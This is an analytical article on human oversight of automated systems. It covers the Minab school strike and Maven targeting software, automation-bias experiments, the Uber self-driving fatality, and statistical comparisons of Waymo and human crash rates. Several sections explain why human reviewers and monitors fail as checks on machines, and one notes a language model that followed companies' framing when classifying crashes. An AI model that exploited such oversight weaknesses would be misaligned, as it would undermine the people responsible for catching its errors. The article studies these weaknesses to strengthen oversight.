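### An inquiry that nobody has published

Donald Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible, although Iran has no Tomahawk missiles. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. By early March a preliminary review had found that the US was probably responsible.

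The full Pentagon inquiry began that month, and officials say it has been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was not released before the elections, and as of November 22 the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to a summary of an Atlantic article in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), from the Russian site 72news.ru.

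Nearly all the detail about decisions inside Centcom therefore comes from unnamed officials, and there are fewer independent accounts than articles. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* both credit Bloomberg for an account that the Los Angeles Times carries in the same words. CNN had its own sources, who agree with Bloomberg's about the old data, the unconnected note and the rush, and anyone can check the satellite images. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven rests mainly on Bloomberg's sources, some of whom may prefer to blame software or Hegseth's cuts rather than their colleagues.

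A UN fact-finding mission on Iran judged the strike more harshly than any American official has. It concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. Its report is not binding. The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

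Just Security had argued earlier, when only preliminary findings were known, that a war crime requires intent and that a mistake based on an old database falls well short of that. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) uses a lower standard that includes serious violations committed recklessly. CNN's report of the disregarded warnings, if accurate, strengthens the case for recklessness. A commander who has been warned that a record is old knows he can't be sure what the building is, even if he doesn't know it's a school.

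### What "the AI did it" could mean

The earliest reports mostly cleared the software. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Semafor's sources said much the same and added that current AI tools are less involved with fixed military sites. Later reports said that Maven had handled and recommended the Minab site, which makes the point about fixed sites less reassuring.

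The school's wrong label came from the intelligence agency's data, and people approved the strike. The published evidence does not support the claim that an AI program picked out the school by itself and people merely obeyed. Similar mistakes happened long before such software existed. In 1999 the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because it had relied on an outdated map.

Maven could still have made the old mistake harder to see. Just Security suggests that if the program took in the agency's labels without verifying them, it may have "laundered" the error by giving it an appearance of analytical confidence. An officer who finds a site in a ranked list, with a weapon and a unit already suggested, may reasonably assume that somebody has checked what it is. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the officers who approved the Minab strike made that assumption.

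The software may also have contributed by speeding up the work. Leaders can more easily demand 1,000 targets in a day when a program prepares the lists in minutes, and the people checking them then have to keep up. But people made the demand, and without Maven they might have asked tired staff to work faster from the same database.

Another possibility is that Maven failed by not checking for stale records. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. In this case, it may be that the company did not consider it Maven's job to find stale records, some staff assumed that Maven was doing it, and nobody did the check. Palantir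 has added a similar check since the strike, which suggests that it was feasible.

Crootof argues that blaming the technology would be a mistake even if investigators confirm that AI played a role, because the Pentagon designed the process and can redesign it. She is right that only people can be expected to fix it. But because the process now includes software, a finding of "human error" is too vague to show them what to fix. Investigators would need to find out what Maven displayed about the age of the Minab record, who saw it, and what they believed the program had already checked.

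## Whether a person who approves or watches is a real check

Organisations that let machines make decisions usually keep a person either "in the loop" to review the decisions, like a commander approving a list of targets, or "on the loop" to monitor the machine, like a safety driver in a test car.

Approving an AI's decisions and watching it operate tend to fail as checks for different reasons. A reviewer may pay close attention and still approve a mistake because nothing on the screen reveals it. A monitor may only need to look up to see the danger, but people stop looking when nothing has gone wrong for hours.

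### What a reviewer can catch

Suppose that targeting support software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. The table compares four ways of reviewing them. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Careful | 5 | 4.5 | 5 of 90.5 (5.5%) |
| Hurried | 1 | 0 | 9 of 99 (9.1%) |
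| Rejects ten at random | 1 | 9 | 9 of 90 (10%) |

The careful reviewer rejects half of the wrong targets and 5% of the right ones. This nearly halves the error rate, but five wrong targets still get through. Having the hurried reviewer is hardly better than having no reviewer.

A reviewer who rejects ten targets at random refuses slightly more often than the careful reviewer but achieves nothing. An armed force therefore can't show that its reviewers are a real check by counting their rejections. Rejections only help if the reviewer has some way of telling wrong targets from right ones.

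That usually requires evidence the software didn't use, such as a recent satellite image in a case like Minab. Finding and studying it takes time. If each check took 20 minutes, one person would need more than 33 hours for the 100 targets.

Nearly half of the careful reviewer's refusals are mistaken, and each of those may delay an operation or let an enemy escape. Colleagues will notice this, whereas a wrong approval may not come to light for months. The share of mistaken refusals also rises as the software improves. If only one target in 100 were wrong, a reviewer with the same error rates would reject about ten correct targets for every wrong one, and commanders might conclude that the reviews were a waste of time.

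An organisation can also make agreeing with the machine the default. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles hit friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a mixture of human and machine failures, with an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings as a contributing factor.

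### Experiments with simulated targets

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 students and one with 423 people online, that tested how easily a machine could change people's minds. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

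The robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong. In fact its advice was random, and the researchers had programmed it to disagree in half the rounds.

When the robot's advice contradicted their identification, the students changed it in 58% of cases and the online participants in 67%. They reversed their decisions about whether to kill at similar rates. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% online, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their identifications in 65% of cases even when a machine gave its advice in a text box.

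Participants could reasonably have changed their minds. If two equally accurate people judge something independently and disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. The participants didn't know that the advice was random, and nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Believing that gave them a good reason to follow its advice, but they had no evidence that it was better. Reviewers of real targets would need to know how often their software is wrong, and about what.

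Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a different task. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

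The main advance since then is a study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets the aircraft task and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI's advice was wrong, civilians followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, according to the researchers' statistical model. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing, but this made little difference to civilians.

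Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice while the civilians scored 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they surveyed the two groups three years apart, and all the cadets attended one American academy while the civilians came from nine countries.

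Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, keeping their own answer when the AI's advice was correct in about 45% of the trials counted. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but acknowledge that some participants may simply have been sure of themselves. They also see it in the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner, which Crootof blames on automation bias.

One likely reason the robot swayed so many more people is that its participants had nothing to check, because the symbol had disappeared. In the easier aircraft rounds, the evidence was in the picture. The tasks and the ways of counting differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast fits the idea that a reviewer needs separate evidence.

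*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, found more resistance. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and nobody with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice or admit how strongly advice has swayed them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, according to research summarised in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). They do worse when failures are rare, so making a machine more reliable can make its monitor less attentive. Similarly, a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate decision aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

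Even an attentive monitor needs time to act. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that drivers took just under three seconds on average, and longer if they were holding a phone or other device. At 45 mph, a car travels about 200 feet in three seconds.

The time drivers take to resume control varies widely around the average. In a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people asked to take over a simulated car at 70 mph, with no emergency, took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Drivers in such experiments usually get a warning, but without one, the person watching also has to notice that something is wrong.

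### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo test car running Uber's experimental automated driving system approached at about 45 mph with a safety driver behind the wheel. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

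| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Kept looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, then predicted that it would continue along the next lane | Kept looking down |
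| 1.5 | Returned to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Returned to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path, and held back braking for a second | Looked up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, although her successive positions would have shown that she was walking across the road. Uber also had not programmed the software to predict that people might cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers reported occasionally seeing people cross that way.

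Uber delayed braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. If the software calculated that a collision was imminent and only hard braking could prevent it, it waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. It gave no alert when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

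The design therefore relied on the safety driver when there was least time to act. Volvo's emergency braking might have compensated for this, but Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

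The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 26.5 seconds straight during an earlier lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. About 19 minutes earlier, the driver had taken control three seconds after the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging. So she could respond to a warning, but her only warning of the crash came a fifth of a second before impact.

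Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). It filmed its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. This driver had completed the route 73 times with the automated driving system on, and Uber had recently rewarded her for her performance.

The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Uber later put a second person back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second delay. It claimed that its new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

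### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. The following year, a grand jury charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduced a term for what can happen to people in her position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when a complex automated system fails, a person who had little control over it may absorb the blame, even if nobody intended that. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, defines the term, this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

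The term fits the Uber case only partly, because Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the crash and watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed a car that depended on one person's constant attention, removed her partner and rarely checked whether she was watching. Punishing her did not fix these problems, and another safety driver in the same job might well have stopped paying attention too.

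Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve a target and can see only the record that the software used. If the record is wrong, the officer has no way to find the mistake. The officer's signature will still make it look as though someone checked the record, and investigators may blame the officer for the mistake.

### When a person can be a real check

Defenders of human control can accept this evidence and still argue that people should be given a better role rather than removed. Even the careful reviewer in the invented example, who misses half the errors, prevents five wrong strikes in every 100 recommendations. Holbrook and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to defer to the robot when their first answer was correct. They were also less likely to defer when they had first identified civilians, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to launch a simulated strike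 than to hold one back.

To be a useful check, a person seems to need enough time, separate evidence, suitable training and the authority to refuse. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. The Uber investigators' calculations suggest that a few seconds can be enough for a driver who is already watching the road. A reviewer needs time to find and study other evidence, which could take minutes or days. The aircraft experiments support the need for separate evidence and, less firmly, for training.

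Authority to refuse is the hardest to judge from these experiments, because participants faced no penalty for disagreeing with the machine and had no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest studying this in team experiments, and also testing sergeants and mid-career officers, who may respond differently from cadets.

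Holbrook and colleagues suggest making reviewers think before they see the machine's answer, and showing that answer only on request. They cite research in which similar measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But their own participants committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first is unlikely to be enough if the reviewer has nothing to check the machine's answer against.

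An organisation can also test its reviewers directly. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An armed force could mix known schools and hospitals with genuine military sites on a practice target list and count how many of each its reviewers reject.

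## Human and machine error compared on the road

If people are an unreliable check on a machine, the machine's own error rate matters more, and so does whether a person in its place would do better. The evidence is much better for driving than for weapons, because police have recorded crashes for decades.

Researchers divide robotaxi crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a human benchmark, because the number of crashes also depends on how many cars are on the road. Waymo's robotaxis had more than 590 crashes in California in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but Waymo also had many more cars on the road.

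### How to make the comparison fair

A fair comparison of human and machine crash rates has to count the same kind of event for both. People generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. Around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Robotaxi companies report far more. Until a rule change in 2025, they had to log events as minor as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park.

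That change makes some trends misleading. The L.A. Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The cars may well have improved, but the companies also no longer have to report some of the smallest collisions.

Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, and it raises its human benchmark to account for them. For every 68 injury crashes in police records, it counts about 100. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the corrected benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

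The human and robotaxi crash rates also have to come from similar streets. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a mediocre fleet in Phoenix could beat the San Francisco average. Waymo uses records of passenger vehicles from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are yearly averages. People crash more often late at night, so this could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on when the robotaxis drive.

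A subtler mistake is to compare a robotaxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, an average fleet would look more than 70% worse than people.

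Finally, small numbers can mislead by chance. Researchers usually give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than the benchmark predicts, a reduction of 95%. This implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the standard formula for rare events gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 99% for the reduction.

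### What the Waymo studies found

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They sorted the crashes into 11 types and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kris Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, so this is a company study.

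The IIHS study is more independent. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes, including 64 involving a Waymo car driving without a safety driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities.

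Some of these judgments may be wrong. For example, the researchers assumed that nobody would have called the police if someone complained of pain but left the scene. But the difference would have disappeared only if they had counted about 200 Waymo crashes instead of 64.

| Study | Who did the work | Driverless miles | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Waymo | 56.7 million | Largest reduction at intersections |
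| IIHS | Insurers' research body | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Waymo | 271.3 million | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths |

Waymo's figure was 92% after about 170 million miles and 94% after 220.6 million. Each edition adds new miles to the old ones, so these results don't independently confirm one another. All three studies in the table depend on Waymo for the number of miles. IIHS did its own count, but it used the companies' crash reports. Waymo's website also features IIHS's chief research officer under "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

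The results vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for the figure to be reliable. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Both San Francisco figures can be right because they cover different years and IIHS's includes crashes that injured nobody. Across all cities, IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

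The human benchmark averages all drivers, including drunk, sleepy and distracted ones. A car that crashes much less than the average driver could therefore have a smaller advantage over a careful driver. Waymo says that nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

People also drive older cars, but that explains very little of the difference in injury claims. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models.

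Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to injure someone partly because some of the cars are empty. A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. Jang, in a preprint that covers all operators, found that 28% of driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Jang concludes that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. The gap is in how often a crash causes an injury, so it doesn't show which cars crash more often.

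An empty car has no driver to injure, which is a real benefit but isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of Waymo's advantage.

### Tesla and other operators

No comparable rate exists for any other robotaxi company. The companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, as IIHS points out. Amazon's Zoox had 18 crashes in California in the first nine months of 2026, according to the L.A. Times. Without mileage, that number can't show whether its cars are safer than Waymo's.

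The same problem applies to Tesla, whose cars lack lidar and may perform very differently. As of October 2026, its robotaxis in Austin stopped running at 11 p.m. because the company was still working on detecting pets in the dark. If Tesla published its miles, a fair benchmark would need to exclude human driving late at night. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that the insurer Lemonade has halved its rate for driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after examining the company's data. But in the cars Tesla sells, that software relies on a person to watch the road, so its record reflects both the machine and the driver.

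Some evidence suggests that crash rates differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early operations in San Francisco, when Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about driverless cars in general. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the L.A. Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than people, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

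### Why deaths are harder to compare

Nearly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, according to Axios. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles in that time, so the rate is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a small fleet of self-driving cars could go years without a death even if it were much more dangerous than human drivers.

Suppose that a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate were r deaths per mile, the probability of such a clean record would be about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

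**upper bound ≈ 3/n**

Human driving results in 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe.

RAND, an American research institute, made this argument in *Driving to Safety* (2016). It used the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and calculated a figure of 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. No company had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles by then. Waymo drove about 50 million between April and June 2026.

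Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. RAND estimated that a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and proposes a different method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

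Waymo has now passed 250 million miles, but not without a death. By the end of August 2026, its driverless cars had been in three fatal crashes, which Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) describes:

- In San Francisco, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind in standstill traffic. The L.A. Times reports that at least five other vehicles were involved and that one person and a pet died.
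- In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian who was crossing illegally, and the impact threw him into the side of an empty Waymo.

Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. On November 16, 2026, an oncoming car struck a Waymo stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026). Police said speed may have contributed.

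Two of the three fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June 2026. With two crashes instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3, so the upper bound is about 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The best single estimate is about 0.7. Waymo's true rate could therefore be well below the national rate or nearly twice as high.

Excluding crashes that Waymo didn't cause would be fair only if the national rate also excluded deaths in crashes where a careful driver was involved but not at fault. Excluding them only for Waymo leaves it with no deaths and an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, and it counts people killed, whereas Waymo's figure counts vehicles in fatal crashes.

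Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, so it counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but Waymo was testing its own software, and simulating crashes that people had caused can't reveal deaths that only a machine would cause.

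### Equal averages, different failures

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do, and the company's count of injury crashes to June 2026 shows that the mix of crashes is also different.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
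| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up about half of Waymo's total. In most of them, the robotaxi is probably the car in front. Human drivers hit another vehicle from behind as often as they are hit. Jang found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit.

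Jang had a language model classify the crashes from the companies' written accounts. In 26 crashes, data on the point of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these, apparently because it followed the companies' framing of events, so Jang used the contact data for this result.

A robotaxi that is hit from behind may have contributed to the crash by braking when a person wouldn't, even if someone else gets the blame. After a crash in Denver in August 2026, two drivers complained that a Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason. Waymo said the car had stopped for a pedestrian, and police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. Jang looked for signs that robotaxis often contribute to crashes this way and found none, since driverless cars in rear-end crashes were standing still slightly less often than human-driven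 ones.

A more important difference is that human errors are mostly independent, while one software flaw is present in every car that runs the same version. Suppose that 1,000 drivers come to flooded roads during a storm. Each has a 1% chance of misjudging the water and crashing, regardless of what the others do. Now replace them with 1,000 driverless cars, and suppose that there is a 1% chance that their software misjudges flooded roads. If it does, they all crash. (The numbers are invented.)

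| | 1,000 people | 1,000 cars with the same software |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of crashes per storm | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no crashes | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of more than 20 crashes | About 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 crash | Practically zero | 1% |

Human drivers and machines have the same number of crashes on average, but a city's hospitals could cope with the human crashes in almost any storm and would be overwhelmed by the machine crashes on one bad night.

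The driverless fleet's average is also harder to estimate. A few storms would give an observer a good estimate for human drivers. But someone who watched the driverless fleet through 50 storms, each time with a new version of the software, would have about a 60% chance of seeing no crashes and might then conclude that the cars were perfect.

The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they can make a fleet's future look more certain than it is. Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, because there would be too few miles to judge each one. Its record is strong evidence of how those versions performed in the situations they met, but weaker evidence about the next release or about places the comparison excludes, such as freeways. CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital* reports that Waymo has stopped using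 freeways after a series of incidents.

Real fleets are less extreme than the example because cars meet a dangerous situation at different times, so a company may be able to stop the fleet after the first few failures. Human errors also aren't fully independent, since an icy night or a badly designed junction can cause many drivers to make mistakes at once. But cars in a fleet do share faults, as Waymo's repeated school-bus violations showed.

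### Would a human have hit the child harder?

Crash rates describe thousands of events. After a single crash, a company may instead argue that a human driver in the same position would have done worse, as Waymo did after its car struck a child in Santa Monica.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) compares the car's impact speed of under 6 mph with the 14 mph that the company's "peer-reviewed model" gave for an attentive human. If that comparison is right, the faster reaction mattered, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

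Waymo has been developing such models for years. Waymo (2022) presented papers on how quickly an attentive, unimpaired driver responds when a collision is about to happen. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, ReD (Reference Driver), based on *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), four of whose seven authors work at Waymo. The company's statement on Santa Monica came months earlier and did not specify which model it had used or what information had gone into it. Peer review of a general method doesn't show that anyone outside Waymo has checked how the company applied it to this crash.

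The federal NTSB has published only preliminary findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left. Five cars were queued at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. Police said she was outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

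The NTSB confirmed that the robotaxi had been travelling at 17 mph and had braked. It hasn't published the speed at impact, so the 6 mph figure still comes only from Waymo. It also hasn't determined the probable cause.

The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The robotaxi was therefore driving legally at that point, but 17 mph was not necessarily a sensible speed. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB places it in a queue of traffic. A driver might well expect children to get out of cars queued outside a school in the morning.

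Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Axios that a careful human would have slowed down earlier or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wanted Waymo to release its video, which could show what the girl was doing before she came out from behind the SUV.

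Waymo's numbers allow a rough test of Koopman's argument. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The square of the robotaxi's speed fell by at least 17² − 6² = 253, compared with 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human driver, who reacted later and so had less room to brake.

| Speed before braking | Robotaxi's speed at impact | Modelled human's speed at impact |
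|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Under 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | At most 11 or 12 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | At most 3 mph |

The robotaxi would probably have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 15 mph, the limit in the school zone it had just passed. An ordinary driver who had slowed to 10 mph would have hit her more gently than the robotaxi did, if at all. The human figures are upper limits because a slower driver also covers less ground before reacting. This is only an approximation, since the speeds are rounded and the girl might have been somewhere else by the time a slower car arrived. But it suggests that a small difference in approach speed could have mattered as much as the machine's faster reaction.

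Waymo's comparison leaves that difference out, because it gives the human driver the robotaxi's speed and position at the moment the child appears. It can show that the software reacted faster than a person would have, but not that a person would have been driving at 17 mph. Many people would have been going faster, and a distracted driver at 25 mph could have injured her much more seriously. The car may therefore have done better than an average driver but worse than a careful one.

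If an approach speed of 17 mph was too fast beside that queue, every other car running the same software would probably make the same mistake in similar conditions. A more useful simulation would start when the car turned the corner, before anyone could see the girl, and compare the car with a range of human drivers who chose their own speeds.

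## Human and machine error compared in targeting

Researchers calculate crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers, but no equivalent rates exist for military strikes. The few published figures on targeting measure different things, and none shows how often people and software would each choose the wrong target.

### Why strikes have no crash rate

The closest equivalent to a crash rate is the share of strikes that harm civilians. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes how CNA, an American research organisation, tracked this rate for the international force in Afghanistan. In January 2011 CNA saw the rate rising for several types of operation and warned headquarters. Headquarters changed its methods, and the rate then fell.

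That worked because CNA was comparing one force with itself from month to month. The rate also depends on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy hides among civilians, so it can't easily show whether one army chooses targets better than another. It also leaves out the targets that staff considered and rejected, and armed forces don't publish how many there were.

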